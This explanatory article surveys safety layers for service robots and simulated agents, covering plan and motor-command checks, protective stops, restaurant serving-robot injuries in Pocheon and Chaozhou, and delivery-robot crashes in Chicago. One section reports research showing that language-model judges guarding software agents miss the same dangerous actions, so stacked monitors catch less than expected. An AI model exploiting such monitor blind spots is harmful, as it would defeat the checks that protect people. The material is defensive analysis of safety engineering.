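# Safety layers for service robots and simulated agents that must not harm people

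## What a safety layer is and where it sits

A safety layer is a part of a robot or simulated agent, separate from the part that chooses actions, that can stop, limit or replace an action before it hurts someone. Factory robots have long had safety layers, often along with a fence around the machine. Service robots work without a fence among customers, residents and passers-by, and many now use a language model to turn instructions in ordinary language into actions. A simulated agent is a program that acts in a virtual home or a text game, where researchers can test a safety check without putting anyone at risk.

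Safety engineers use "hazard" for a possible source of injury, such as a full cup of just-boiled tea, and "harm" for the injury itself, such as a scald. A safety layer has to act on hazards, because it has already failed if harm occurs.

### From the instruction to the motors

Suppose a café robot's owner tells it to carry hot tea to a table. A small child is playing on the floor between the counter and the table.

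The instruction goes first to the planner, which turns a task into a sequence of steps. Here the steps might be to drive to the counter, take the cup, drive to the window table and put the cup down. To carry out each step, a controller sends commands to the motors many times a second, setting the speed of the left and right wheels. Meanwhile, software uses data from cameras and a laser scanner to list what is nearby, such as a chair, a table and a moving person a metre and a half ahead.

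A pre-action check is a test that a proposed action must pass before the machine carries it out. It can sit at four places along this path.

A check on the instruction can use only its words and perhaps the identity of the person asking. It can refuse a request to pour tea over the child, but it cannot catch a danger that arises in carrying out an innocent request such as "take the tea to the window table". *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of safety in robots run by learned models, notes that an instruction with no harmful wording can still lead to dangerous movement, and that a text filter does not test whether the movement respects the limits of the hardware or the room.

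A safety check on the plan covers the whole sequence of actions, so it can reject a plan that leaves a cup on a low stool within a child's reach. But the planner may have written the plan before the robot set off, and the child may have moved since.

A safety layer that checks each step individually can use a current image of the room. A guard model can do this check. It is a trained model that judges whether a proposed action is dangerous in the scene it is shown. It is often a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and answers in text.

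A safety layer at the motor command has very little time to act and only a few facts to use, mostly positions, speeds and distances. A protective stop halts the robot automatically when a sensor finds something too close. A motion filter is gentler and changes the command only as much as needed to keep a stated safety condition true. Neither has information about tea, for example, unless another part of the robot supplies it.

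Some robots have no written plan to inspect, because a vision-language-action model turns camera images and an instruction directly into motor commands. Kim, Chen and colleagues (2026) write in *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* that the check on motor commands becomes the main safeguard for such robots. They also warn that checking commands one at a time can miss a series that moves an arm step by step into a dangerous position, even though each command looks reasonable.

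None of these checks can test the rule "Do not burn a child" as written. Something must first link "child" to a shape in the camera image, "burn" to a cup whose heat an ordinary camera does not detect, and "do not" to a distance or a speed. Linking a word or rule to the objects and measurements in the present scene is called grounding.

### Motion, decisions and conduct towards people

Kim and colleagues divide robot safety into three kinds. Action safety means that the robot moves without colliding with anything, pushing a joint past its limit or using excessive force. Decision safety means that its actions make sense given what things are and what they do. One of their examples is that a robot must not put a soft toy on a hot stove, a rule that cannot be expressed as a limit on speed or force. A robot constitution, a list of plain-language rules that a model must apply when judging a robot's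 actions, mostly addresses decision safety. Human-centred safety means that people find the robot predictable and understandable, and trust it about as much as it deserves.

The café robot can fail at any of these separately. It can clip the child with its base. It can keep the distance from her that its collision rule requires but hold the tea directly above her head. Or it can avoid both failures and still confuse her father, who assumes the robot will stop and so leaves her where she is.

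The terms for this three-part division are newer than the concerns behind it. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) had already given each of the three a separate clause in its 2014 standard for this kind of machine, *Robots and robotic devices — Safety requirements for personal care robots*. The standard has about eight pages on hazards from robot motion, about one on incorrect autonomous decisions, and less than one on people's lack of awareness of robots, which is a rough indication of how much attention each received. Even for motion, the committee noted that no exhaustive, internationally recognised data existed on pain or injury limits for impacts, and it left fuller figures for groups such as children to possible future editions. The successor, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, was still an unpublished draft in June 2026 and divides its space in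 much the same way.

### Why one check cannot cover all three

Kim and colleagues argue that each of four approaches to safety leaves a gap. A motion filter cannot infer that handing someone a knife is dangerous in a particular setting. A model that screens plans can recognize that danger, but it is too slow to prevent a collision, and a sound plan can still go wrong when a wheel slips. Methods that learn people's preferences help the robot behave as people prefer, but they provide no hard stop. Training the robot's own model to behave safely helps in ordinary cases, but if that training fails, nothing else keeps an unsafe command from reaching the motors.

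In *Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required for Safe LLM Agent Deployment*, Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) base their case on when the information needed for each safety check becomes available. In their example, a caregiver tells a robot to visit Rooms 12, 15 and 18 before three o'clock, see whether the residents have had enough to drink, bring water if needed, and not disturb anyone during rest periods. Before the robot has sensed anything, a check can compare the plan with the request and the house rules, and reject a plan that enters a bedroom during rest hours. Detecting a clinical procedure under way in Room 15 requires sensor data. No data from before the robot moves will show that a resident is about to step into the corridor on the way to Room 12. Because these three problems can only be detected at different times, a single early check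 would have to rely on guesses about the later ones, or assume the worst and block nearly everything.

One large component could run all three tests in turn. Bensalem and colleagues answer that this would be the same three layers with the boundaries between them hidden, and harder to audit. That seems right, but it narrows the claim to a need for checks at three moments, which is all the timing argument shows. The case for three separate pieces of equipment rests on being able to test each one alone and on keeping one fault from disabling them all.

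Their scheme also requires the check on intent to finish before the robot observes anything. This is awkward in the café example, where carrying tea across the room is a sensible decision until the child sits down in the way. Both papers argue for several layers, but Kim and colleagues let their check on decisions use sensor data, so the two sets of three layers do not match. Both are position papers, and neither tests its full design on a working robot.

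Separate checks can also interfere with each other. Kim and colleagues describe a household robot carrying a hot pan when a child walks towards its path. A plan check with a fixed rule against hot objects near children rejects the plan, and the robot freezes while still holding the pan. This is not obviously a safe state, meaning one in which the machine no longer endangers anyone. Their alternative replaces the rule with a keep-out zone around the child, with a radius of 1.0 metre for a hot object instead of the 0.3 metres needed to avoid a collision. The robot slows down and takes the pan to a more distant spot, stopping only if it cannot keep that clearance. The two distances are illustrations, not measurements, but the example rightly turns "hot" into a number that a motion filter can use.

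*Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) describes the general difficulty with layers. Planners contain the rules about tasks, while controllers contain those about collisions and balance. Unless engineers work out how the two fit together, a guarantee at one level can fail unnoticed at another.

### What the errors add up to

A check can either let a dangerous action through, which is called a missed hazard, or block a harmless one, which is called a false stop. How much each error matters depends heavily on how rare dangerous actions are.

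The following figures are invented for illustration. Suppose a check catches 95% of dangerous actions and wrongly blocks 2% of harmless ones, and suppose that 1 action in 10,000 is dangerous. Over a million actions the check produces this:

| | Blocked | Let through |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 dangerous actions | 95 | 5 missed hazards |
| 999,900 harmless actions | 19,998 false stops | 979,902 |

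The robot stops about 20,000 times, and roughly one stop in 211 is for a real danger. At one action a second, that is a needless stop about every 50 seconds, which the café's staff probably wouldn't tolerate. Cutting the false-stop rate twentyfold, to 0.1%, still leaves about ten false stops for every correct one.

The effect of a given error rate also depends on where the check sits on the path. A plan check that wrongly blocks 2% of harmless plans stops one harmless errand in fifty. A motor-command check with the same error rate, running a hundred times a second, would wrongly block a command about twice a second.

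### When two checks are worth two

Adding a second check seems like an easy way to deal with the five missed hazards. If each check independently misses 5% of dangerous actions, the pair should miss 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of them, or one in 400.

That calculation is correct only if the errors are independent, meaning that a miss by one check doesn't change the chance that the other misses. In general, the pair's miss rate is the first check's miss rate multiplied by the share of those misses that the second check also misses. If the second check misses half of what got past the first, the pair misses 2.5%. If both always fail on the same cases, the pair misses 5%, and the second check catches nothing extra but may add false stops. When either check can halt the robot, two independent checks, each with a 2% false-stop rate, block nearly 4% of harmless actions, about 39,600 in the example.

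Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how far the joint miss rates of real checks depart from the product of their individual miss rates. The checks guarded software agents, not robots, against dangers such as deleting a company's live database. Yang tested several language models acting as judges and a fixed set of 174 text-matching rules on 1,119 labelled actions, 560 of which should have been blocked. Two judges from the same vendor each missed 10.5% of the dangerous actions. Multiplying their miss rates gives a joint rate of 1.1%, but the measured rate was 5.2%. Swapping in a judge from another vendor helped little. The fixed rules alone missed 13.4%, more than either judge, but the rules and one judge together missed 1.3%, close to the predicted 1.4%.

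Yang's stricter count does not treat passing a case to a human as stopping it. On that count, the typical correlation between two judges' misses was 0.43, where 0 means no association and 1 means they miss exactly the same cases. If two checks have the same miss rate *p* and their misses have correlation *φ*, the probability that both miss a case is *p*² + *φp*(1 − *p*). With a 5% miss rate and a correlation of 0.43, this is about 2.3%, roughly nine times the 0.25% expected if the misses were independent.

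Yang claims only that the data showed no link between the rules' misses and the judges' misses, not that the two checks are independent. A check that differs from the judges must also cover the relevant cases. On a set of cloud-computing cases that the rules did not cover, the rules missed 52.9% of the dangerous actions. Part of the overlap between judges probably comes from cases that are hard for any judge, but Yang's estimate of that part ranges from 32% to 62% depending on the method, and the cause of the rest is unclear from the data. The study also did not test actions designed to get past both checks, as an attacker's would be.

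Other work on language models supports this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions and found that their mistakes overlapped substantially, and more so among the more accurate models. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine judges from seven model families counted for about two independent votes.

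Multiplying failure rates also works only where both checks can catch the same danger. A check on house rules does not back up a check on arm force. Where each layer covers a different kind of failure, all of them have to work. Bensalem and colleagues give illustrative success rates of 95%, 90% and 92% for their three layers. In the worst case the failures never coincide, so the failure rates add up to 23% and the robot is safe at least 77% of the time. If poor sensors lower the middle layer's success rate to 75%, that minimum falls to 62%, and improving the other two layers to 99% raises it only to 73%.

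Kim and colleagues concede that a robot's guard may be hard to make independent when it is itself a large pretrained model, since models from different companies can share training data and design choices. Bensalem and colleagues suggest building the motion check on a model of the robot's physics that shares nothing with the language model. That would help with errors of reasoning, but if the planner, guard model and motion filter all rely on one camera, all three would still miss a child sitting out of its view behind a table leg.

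## Serving robots in restaurants: the protective stop

A serving robot is a wheeled stand with a stack of trays that carries dishes from a restaurant's kitchen to its tables. Staff load the trays and enter a table number for each one, and the robot drives to each table along a route on a stored map. It needs no language model and very little planning, so the protective stop, the check nearest the motors, provides most of the protection for diners.

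### How the robot detects people

The diagram in Keenon Robotics' *Keenon Smart Delivery Robot User Manual Keenbot T8* (2022) shows typical equipment: a laser scanner, two stereo cameras, an anti-collision strip and a stop button. The scanner sweeps a beam in a flat plane and measures the distance to whatever the beam hits. The stereo cameras estimate depth by comparing two views of the same scene, and they cover some of the space above and below that plane. The strip detects contact, so it can only limit an impact that has already begun.

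A simple protective stop uses these distances to define two zones ahead of the robot. The robot slows down when something enters the outer zone and stops when something enters the inner zone. Keenon Robotics describes its version only in general terms. Its T8 robot combines its sensors to assess obstacles ahead, and it can slow down, stop and sound a warning.

Each of these sensors has gaps. Pudu Technology's *bellabot User manual* (2020) warns that black, mirrored or fully transparent surfaces between 16 and 22 cm above the floor can disturb the scanner, and that restaurant owners may have to put stickers on them. The scanner's beam presumably runs at that height, where it would hit a standing child's shins but pass under a table top and over a hand flat on the floor, so the cameras have to detect those. Light can interfere with the cameras, and Keenon Robotics rules out places near sunny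 windows. The newer BellaBot Pro has two front cameras, three depth cameras and a scanner, a combination that Pudu Robotics says reduces its blind spots.

Such a gap can lead to a collision. On 28 September 2026, a police patrol robot in Goyang, South Korea, drove into a folding table in a public square and broke about 20 flower pots. The robot had failed to recognise the lower part of the table as an obstacle, according to 김 (2026), in *도로 순찰하던 AI 로봇, 테이블 들이받아 화분 20여 개 '와장창'*.

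The makers do not expect the automatic stop to prevent every accident. Pudu Technology forbids anyone to block the BellaBot suddenly at high speed, despite its automatic obstacle avoidance, because this could cause an accident. Keenon Robotics prohibits using the T8 in children's play areas and wants an operator who can respond at once while it is moving. Bear Robotics' *Safety Precautions* requires staff to watch the Servi Plus at peak times, when they have the least attention to spare, and to stop it by hand if a collision looks likely.

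### How much room a stop needs

Suppose a robot moves at speed *v*, takes a time *t* to detect a person and start braking, and then slows at a constant rate *a*. It travels *vt* before the brakes act and *v*²/2*a* while they act. A person walking towards it at speed *w* keeps walking for the whole of that time, which is *t* + *v*/*a*. To come to rest before they touch, the robot must detect the person at a distance of at least

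*S* = *vt* + *v*²/2*a* + *w*(*t* + *v*/*a*)

A robot moving at 1.0 m/s, with a reaction time of 0.2 seconds and braking at 1.5 m/s², travels 0.20 m before braking and 0.33 m while braking. It stops after 0.53 m and 0.87 seconds. Someone walking briskly toward it at 1.6 m/s covers 1.39 m in that time, so the required separation is 1.92 m.

The BellaBot's speed is adjustable from 0.5 to 1.2 m/s. With the other assumptions unchanged, that range gives:

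| Robot speed | Robot travels | Time to stop | Person walks | Separation needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 m/s | 0.18 m | 0.53 s | 0.85 m | 1.04 m |
| 1.0 m/s | 0.53 m | 0.87 s | 1.39 m | 1.92 m |
| 1.2 m/s | 0.72 m | 1.00 s | 1.60 m | 2.32 m |

At every speed, the person's walking accounts for most of the distance. A real installation would also need a margin for sensor error and for an outstretched arm. A child running at 3 m/s would raise the middle figure to 3.1 m. ISO's draft revision of the service-robot standard refers engineers to ISO 13855 for approach speeds. In a footnote, ISO asks them to consider whether the ISO 13855 data suit elderly people and children.

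Restaurants don't have this much room. The T8 is 38 cm wide and Keenon Robotics accepts an aisle of 55 cm, which leaves about 8 cm on either side. The BellaBot needs an aisle of at least 80 cm. Diners sit well within 1.9 m of both robots, so a robot that had to keep that distance in every direction could hardly move between the tables. A usable stop zone has to be narrow and point forwards, which means assuming that the people beside the aisle will stay where they are.

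A child who steps out from between two tables breaks that assumption. If she appears 0.6 m ahead and walks towards the robot at 1 m/s, a robot travelling at 1.0 m/s with the braking figures above hits her after about 0.3 seconds, still moving at 0.84 m/s. A robot travelling at 0.5 m/s also hits her, but far less hard, because it has slowed to 0.16 m/s by then.

### A stop separate from the navigation software

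If the program that steers the robot also decides when to stop it, a single software fault can disable both steering and stopping. Factories and warehouses deal with this by using separate equipment for the stop. A safety-rated scanner monitors a zone, and a safety controller cuts power to the motors when something enters it, whatever the navigation software is doing.

Makers of industrial mobile robots document such functions one by one. MiR's *Safety functions overview* lists what triggers each function, what the robot does, and the probability of a dangerous failure per hour of use. Pressing the emergency stop, for example, cuts the drive power and engages spring-applied brakes, and the robot stays put until someone releases the button and presses restart. The Robot Report's *MiR AMRs receive 13 safety certifications from TÜV Rheinland* (2023) describes the certification of 13 of the safety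 functions on two MiR models, including personnel detection, overspeed and field switching, which swaps one scanner zone for another.

The T8 manual gives much less detail. Its passage on obstacle avoidance credits the robot's "own judgment" and gives no stopping distance, no failure rate and no indication that the stop runs separately from navigation. The T8 may have a separate stop circuit, but a restaurant owner cannot tell from that description. The manual also warns that the robot will keep rolling if someone presses the emergency stop on a slope. On a level floor, a wheeled robot stays upright when its motors stop, whereas a walking robot may fall.

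Such equipment needs checking after it leaves the factory. For a larger model, Keenon Robotics' *Keenon Smart Delivery Robot User Manual Keenbot T5 Pro* (2022) prescribes an inspection of the safety functions every six months. The robot stops working a week before the deadline and displays a reminder, a sensible way to make sure that a busy restaurant has the inspection done.

A robot can lose its obstacle detection without anyone intending it, as an accident at a Shenzhen trade fair in November 2016 shows. *孩子在餐厅跑动，被送餐机器人撞倒受伤，责任算谁的？* (方, 2026), a People's Daily report on robot injuries, says that an exhibitor's employee pressed "forward" instead of "back", and the robot drove into a glass panel, whose shards cut a visitor's ankle. According to the manufacturer, the robot's face cover was open, which had switched off the obstacle sensors.

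Certificates for robots in public places are hard to compare. LG (2022) announced its ServeBot as the first commercial service robot certified to UL 3300, an American safety standard for such machines. Yet the testing company UL Solutions, in IMPO's *Safety Group Gives First Certification to Customer-Facing Robot*, describes a shelf-scanning supermarket robot called Tally as the first robot for public environments that it has certified, also to UL 3300. The tests on Tally covered fire, electric shock and safe autonomous movement, but not what happens when a child knocks a bowl off a tray.

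### What the standards ask for

Both Keenon manuals declare conformity with ISO 13482, the 2014 standard for personal care robots. By June 2026, ISO had registered the final draft of the standard's successor for formal approval, but makers could still claim conformity only with the 2014 edition.

The draft standard treats most hazards in the same order. A maker should first design the hazard out, then add safeguards such as a protective stop, and then inform the user about the remaining risk. The maker must also carry out a risk assessment for any use that the standard's own measures do not fit. The manuals rely heavily on the third step, informing the user. For example, "Take care with hot dishes" is information for the user, whereas a lid would be a design measure.

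The draft requires a stated level of reliability for safeguards that depend on electronics. ISO bases that level on how severe the injury could be, how probable the hazardous event is, and whether the person could avoid it. Under the related standard ISO 13849, the levels run from *a* to *e*, each with a permitted range for dangerous failures per hour. If robots had one dangerous failure per million hours, a thousand of them running 12 hours a day would accumulate 4.4 million hours a year, and about four stops would fail in that time.

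That rate counts only equipment faults. It excludes cases where a working scanner misses a crawling toddler because its beam passes too high, and these may well be the more common failure in a restaurant.

The draft has clauses on collisions and on physical contact during interaction, and it defines "allowed contact" as contact that the manufacturer permits. The ISO committee lacked injury data in 2014, and without such data, speed is the easiest thing to limit. A fully loaded T8 weighs 55 kg and has 27.5 joules of kinetic energy at 1 m/s, but about 7 joules at half that speed.

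ISO 10218, the safety standard for industrial robots, includes rules for machines that work close to people. The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025) explains that the new edition added the requirements for collaborative robots, which ISO had previously published separately. A restaurant cannot apply these rules directly, because the scope of the standard itself, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), excludes service robots and any situation in which "the public, all ages or non-working adults have access".

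This is probably because a factory controls who comes near its robots and can train those people. The head of a robot company similarly told 方 that industrial robots used to stay on dedicated sites with trained operators, whereas robots now work in shopping centres and exhibition halls. DIN's *Robotics*, a project notice from the German standards body, presents the service-robot standard as the complement to ISO 10218 for non-industrial settings.

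Neither route settles what to do when a trained neural network decides whether a shape is a person. Engineers can estimate a switch's failure rate from its parts, but they can't do this for a network, because its misses depend on what is in front of the camera, such as a child half hidden by a tablecloth. The EU's Machinery Regulation, (EU) 2023/1230, partly addresses this by requiring an independent body to assess safety components with self-evolving behaviour based on machine learning. As adopted in 2023, the regulation applies from January 2027. The term "self-evolving" fits a system that keeps learning in use better than a network that its maker trains once and then freezes, so it is debatable whether the requirement covers an ordinary person detector.

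### The burn in Pocheon and the fall in Chaozhou

On the afternoon of 14 November 2026, a serving robot carrying galbitang, a hot short-rib soup, collided with a young boy in the corridor of a restaurant in Pocheon, South Korea. The broadcaster JTBC showed security camera footage of the collision. The Korea Daily's *Serving Robot Accident* (2026) describes the boy walking towards the robot, turning to look behind him and continuing without looking ahead. The soup spilled onto his arm, causing second-degree burns that needed treatment twice within a week. Doctors reportedly want to monitor the burn for a year.

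The accounts differ slightly on the moment before the collision. According to 김 (2026), *서빙로봇과 '쾅' 부딪친 아이, 화상 입어…"형사 고소 진행중*, the boy had turned back again and was about to move off when the robot reached him.

The rest comes from the boy's guardian, who says that the child was not running or playing and that there should have been a cover, a guard or a lower shelf for hot dishes. He is discussing compensation with the restaurant's insurer and is reportedly pursuing a criminal complaint. Neither account includes the restaurant's version, the make of the robot, its speed, or whether it braked. The stop may have failed, or the boy may have walked into a robot that had stopped as designed.

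In March 2024 a delivery robot in a restaurant in Chaozhou, in southern China, knocked down a child under four who was running about, and the fall split the skin at the child's left eyebrow. The restaurant paid part of the medical costs and waived the bill for the meal, but the two sides could not agree on compensation. The family sued for a little over 10,000 yuan, alleging that there were no safety signs and too little protection. The restaurant replied that its staff had repeatedly asked the mother to watch the child, and asked the court to dismiss the claim.

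The court found that the restaurant had not proved it met its duty to keep customers safe. It also found the guardian at fault for poor supervision, and it made the restaurant bear 50% of the loss. According to 方, the judgment was based on the conduct of the restaurant and the guardian, and did not establish whether the robot detected the child or how fast the robot was moving.

### Heat, height and a child who keeps walking

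The protective stop uses the same clearance around people whether the robot is carrying cold noodles or boiling soup, even though a soup spill can put someone in hospital. The wider keep-out zone that Kim and colleagues propose for hot objects would help, but only if the robot receives a signal that its load is hot.

A zone on a floor map also leaves out height, so it doesn't show what would fall on a person at its edge. The T8 is 1.10 m tall, about the height of a five-year-old, so a bowl on one of its upper trays can be level with a child's face or shoulder.

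The stop rule also covers only the robot's own motion. A robot that is standing still satisfies the rule, but a child who walks into its tray can still tip a bowl over. In Pocheon, a perfect protective stop might have softened the collision without preventing the burn.

Stopping can cause a spill. When a robot brakes at 1.5 m/s², the surface of a liquid it carries tilts by about 9 degrees. In a bowl 16 cm across, the soup rises 1.2 cm at the front edge, and sloshing can take it higher. Halving the braking rate halves that rise but lengthens the required separation from 1.9 m to 3.3 m, so the robot must detect people much sooner. Better suspension helps a little. LG전자's *‘LG 클로이 서브봇’, 더 똑똑해졌다* (2023) describes six independently sprung wheels that are meant to limit spilling from sudden stops, sudden starts and vibration.

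### Covers, low shelves and aisle rules

A lid that stays on when the bowl tips is the most direct remedy, because it works whether or not the robot detects anyone. Fitting it takes the kitchen some time, and somebody has to remember to do it. In 2020, Pudu Technology already advised against delivering soup without specially made trays. Keenon Robotics asks for a trial run with hot or unstable dishes to make sure nothing spills, but this tests the floor and the braking, not a collision with a child.

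The guardian's suggestion of low shelves involves a trade-off. Soup that falls from a low tray is less likely to land on a child's face or arms, but a toddler can reach the bowl more easily. Space is also limited. The T8 carries one table's order per tray, so hot dishes for three tables cannot all go on the bottom tray. The BellaBot's software selects the higher trays first by default. If low trays are safer for soup, that default is wrong for soup and would be easy to change.

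Staff could also tell the robot when a tray is hot. They already enter a table number for each tray, and a button marked "hot" would let the robot lower its speed, widen its zones and refuse to carry the tray on an upper shelf. This is a basic form of grounding that uses a cook instead of a temperature sensor. It would fail whenever the cook forgot to press the button.

Aisle rules address where people and robots meet. Xie Zefen, the judge in the Chaozhou case, advises restaurants to put up clear warning signs, plan sensible routes, inspect the robots regularly, train staff and show customers the robot's path. Route planning seems the most effective of these measures, since a robot that never uses the corridor to the toilets cannot meet a child there. Signs do little to protect a three-year-old. The BellaBot Pro projects a light on the floor as it approaches a crossing, which may warn an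 adult coming round a corner but would probably not have warned a boy who was looking behind him.

Speed limits are easy to implement and reduce the force of any collision. Pudu Technology recommends medium speed or below, and Bear Robotics tells installers not to change the preset speed. A robot that continuously adjusted its speed to its distance from the nearest person would lose less time than one with a low fixed limit.

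### Who holds the robot's records

Security footage can show that a robot hit a child, but rarely why. The scanner may have missed her, or it may have detected her but the brakes acted late. Staff may have raised the speed or sent the robot down an aisle that was too narrow. Investigators could distinguish these causes if the robot logged its sensor readings, stop commands and wheel speeds for the last few seconds before the collision.

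LG유플러스's *‘U+로봇’ 고도화… 원격으로 문제점 미리 파악해 사용성 ↑* (2023) describes a Korean platform that collects hardware, usage and status data from serving robots in real time and stores them on a central server, so dealers can spot faults before a restaurant reports them. The company holds these data for maintenance. Zheng Fei, a law professor quoted by 方, points out that injured people struggle to obtain such logs, which makes it harder for them to prove fault or cause.

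China's Supreme People's Court issued opinions on disputes involving artificial intelligence in September 2026. Article 9 confirms that producers and sellers are liable when a defect in an AI product causes damage. Article 17, which may matter more in practice, allows a party who cannot collect evidence for objective reasons to ask the court to obtain it. The court can also do so on its own initiative when necessary. A family in the same position as the one in Chaozhou could use this article to ask the court to obtain the robot's log, if the company has kept it.

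Keeping the log is a separate problem. Hangzhou's regulation on robots, in force since May 2026, encourages makers to give each machine a code and to record its production, sale, maintenance and disposal. This record shows who last serviced a robot, but not what its scanner detected in the second before a collision. Zheng wants rules on retaining accident data, and suggests courts consider adjusting the burden of proof when the company holds most of the evidence. Under such a rule, a maker that had deleted the log could find it much harder to blame the child.

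## Delivery robots on Chicago's pavements: what operating records show

A pavement delivery robot is a small four-wheeled vehicle with a lidded compartment that carries meals from a restaurant to a customer's door. It travels among people who did not choose to be near a robot, on streets that restaurant owners cannot rearrange. Companies now cite long mileage records as evidence that these robots are safe. Chicago is a good place to test such claims because two companies that approach human control differently operate there, and a robot from each smashed a glass bus shelter in the same week of March 2026.

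City of Chicago's *Personal Delivery Device (PDD) Pilot Program Passes Chicago City Council* describes the pilot that the council approved in 2022. Companies operate under an emerging business permit, and the city's business and transport departments jointly manage the terms. Coco Robotics obtained its licence in November 2024 and Serve Robotics started in September 2025, according to CBS News' *Chicago Ald. Daniel La Spata seeks feedback about rolling delivery robots*. By spring 2026 the two had about 100 robots in the city. CBS News' *Serve Robotics expands food delivery robot service to Chicago's South Side* (2026) reports that Serve moved into three South Side neighbourhoods with more than 48,000 residents in early December 2026. The pilot lapses in May 2027 unless the council acts.

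### Speed, sensors, remote staff and city rules

Limiting speed is the simplest safety layer. Coco says its robots have a top speed of about 5 mph (2.2 m/s), nearly twice the maximum of the BellaBot serving robot. At that speed, a robot with the reaction time and braking assumed earlier for a serving robot needs 2.1 m to stop, not counting the distance covered by a person walking towards it.

Coco's robots detect obstacles with all-round cameras and laser sensors, and Serve's use three sensors and several cameras. Remote staff watch the robots over a network connection and can take control. City rules apply earlier, much like a check on a plan, because they limit where a robot may go. They can keep robots off a narrow pavement but can't stop one that is about to hit somebody.

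The companies differ most in how much people drive the robots. WBEZ's *Inside the debate behind Chicago’s food delivery robots* (2026) reports that a person always monitors Coco's robots, while Serve's largely drive themselves and people step in when needed.

A remote operator is slow to stop a robot in an emergency. If the network adds half a second of delay and the operator takes one second to react, a robot moving at 5 mph travels 3.4 m before it starts braking and a total of 5.0 m before it stops. If one operator watched four robots in turn for two seconds each, each robot would go unwatched for six seconds at a time, long enough to travel 13 m at that speed.

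Remote staff are better suited to slower decisions, such as whether to wait behind a parked van. If the video shows a hazard that the robot's software has missed, staff can catch it only if they are watching continuously, because the robot sends no request for help with an obstacle it hasn't detected.

Serve is trying to rely less on its supervisors. Its new navigation model cut human interventions by a third and raised speed in crowded places by more than 50%, according to company figures in Reuters' *Serve Robotics lance un modèle d'IA pour des robots plus rapides*. Neither figure measures safety. Interventions may have fallen because the robots cope better, or because they no longer flag some situations in which a person would have helped. The robots may be faster because they hesitate less, or because they drive faster past people, and driving 50% faster more than doubles the energy of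 an impact.

### The two bus-shelter crashes

On Sunday 22 March 2026, a Serve robot named Nasir drove into the side panel of a bus shelter in West Town. The Spokesman-Review's *Food delivery robots shatter 2 Chicago bus shelters* describes security footage in which the robot rolls straight into the glass. Two days later, a Coco robot shattered the glass of a shelter on North Avenue in Old Town. Nobody was hurt in either crash. The city confirmed that both robots had made the initial contact with the glass, and held the companies responsible for repair costs.

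*Delivery robots still learning from ‘edge cases,’ scientists say* (2026), a newspaper article republished by the University of Pennsylvania's GRASP Lab, a robotics laboratory, gives the fullest account of the causes. Serve's chief executive, Ali Kashani, said that three sensors had failed at once and that the robot's video showed how hard the glass was to see. He seems to mean that the sensors missed the glass, not that they broke. Kashani compares the design to layers of Swiss cheese, each with holes that another layer usually covers.

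Carl Hansen, Coco's head of government relations, attributed the company's crash to dull light, which he said had made the glass hard to detect, and to a remote operator's decision to get round a post by driving through the shelter. He also said the crash "was not a sensor malfunction". Both statements can be true if the sensors were working normally but could not reliably detect clean glass. In that case, the operator may have been relying on images that did not show the glass.

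These are the companies' own explanations, given without the sensor readings behind them. The time of each crash is also uncertain. GRASP Lab puts the Serve crash at about 4 p.m. and the Coco crash at about 8.30 a.m. The Spokesman-Review puts the Serve crash in the morning, and CBS News' *Second delivery robot crashes into bus shelter, this time in Old Town* reports that a viewer spotted the Coco robot just before 4 p.m. The discrepancy matters when light is part of the explanation, and a time-stamped log would resolve it.

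The Coco crash also raises doubts about remote supervision as a safety layer. The operator was supposed to catch the robot's mistakes, but according to Coco, the operator gave the dangerous command. A remote driver does the work of a planner, so something needs to check the driver's commands too. An onboard stop that could overrule the operator would have helped only if it had detected the glass.

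Serve responded with software that slows its robots near bus shelters. This is crude but sensible grounding, since a robot that cannot detect a pane of glass can still use a map of the shelters. The software does not help if a shelter is missing from the map or a glass shop door is standing open. Coco told its operators never to drive through a shelter and gave them more training. A no-go zone around every mapped shelter would enforce that rule even if an operator forgot it.

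### Why glass is hard to detect

Cameras and laser scanners depend on light coming back from a surface, and clean glass returns very little. Ordinary glass reflects about 4% of head-on light at each face, so roughly 92% passes through the pane. The reflected light leaves at an angle, as from a mirror, and mostly misses the scanner unless the beam hits the glass almost squarely. A laser scanner may therefore measure the distance to a wall behind the shelter and record the space in front of that wall as empty.

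Stereo cameras have a related problem with clean glass. The details they match between their two views belong to whatever is behind the glass, or may belong to a reflection of the street, which appears at the wrong distance.

Dirt helps robots detect glass because it scatters light in all directions. Vijay Kumar, the University of Pennsylvania's dean of engineering, told the newspaper that winter grime makes shelters easier to detect and that rain can make the glass transparent again. He said he would bet that changes in illumination and reflection had contributed to the crashes, but that the cause was hard to know.

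Kashani did not say what Serve's three sensors were. If they all relied on light, all three could have missed a clean pane of glass, which is a plausible but unestablished explanation of the crash. Clear glass reflects sound, and Malakhi Hopkins, a doctoral student in Kumar's laboratory, is working on an ultrasonic sensor that detects the echo. It measures depth only coarsely, but well enough to show that something is in the way.

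### One crash in a million miles

After its crash, Coco said that its robots had covered more than a million miles and had never before hit "a structure like this". This gives a very uncertain estimate of one such crash per million miles, because it is based on a single crash.

If crashes happen independently and at a steady average rate, the number in a million miles follows a Poisson distribution. Where the average is *λ*, the probability of no crash is e^(−*λ*) and the probability of exactly one is *λ*e^(−*λ*). To find the highest rate that fits the record, raise *λ* until seeing one crash or none has only a 2.5% chance:

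e^(−*λ*)(1 + *λ*) = 0.025, which gives *λ* ≈ 5.6

To find the lowest, reduce *λ* until seeing at least one crash has only a 2.5% chance:

1 − e^(−*λ*) = 0.025, which gives *λ* ≈ 0.03

The 95% interval therefore runs from about 0.03 to 5.6 crashes per million miles, and its top is more than 200 times its bottom.

Coco quoted its mileage because a crash had just happened, so the million miles may be the distance its robots covered before their first crash. If so, the upper limit falls to 3.7 crashes per million miles. Either way, the record rules out a crash every 100,000 miles, but not one every 300,000.

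Coco's million miles also come from all its cities. In Chicago, the two companies together logged nearly 30,000 pavement miles in 2025. If we generously assume that they drove as far again by 24 March 2026, two shelter crashes in 60,000 miles is a rate of 33 per million miles, with a 95% interval from 4 to 120. This rate overstates the danger because Chicago was singled out for its crashes. Still, Chicago may be harder for the robots than other cities, and a company-wide average would hide that.

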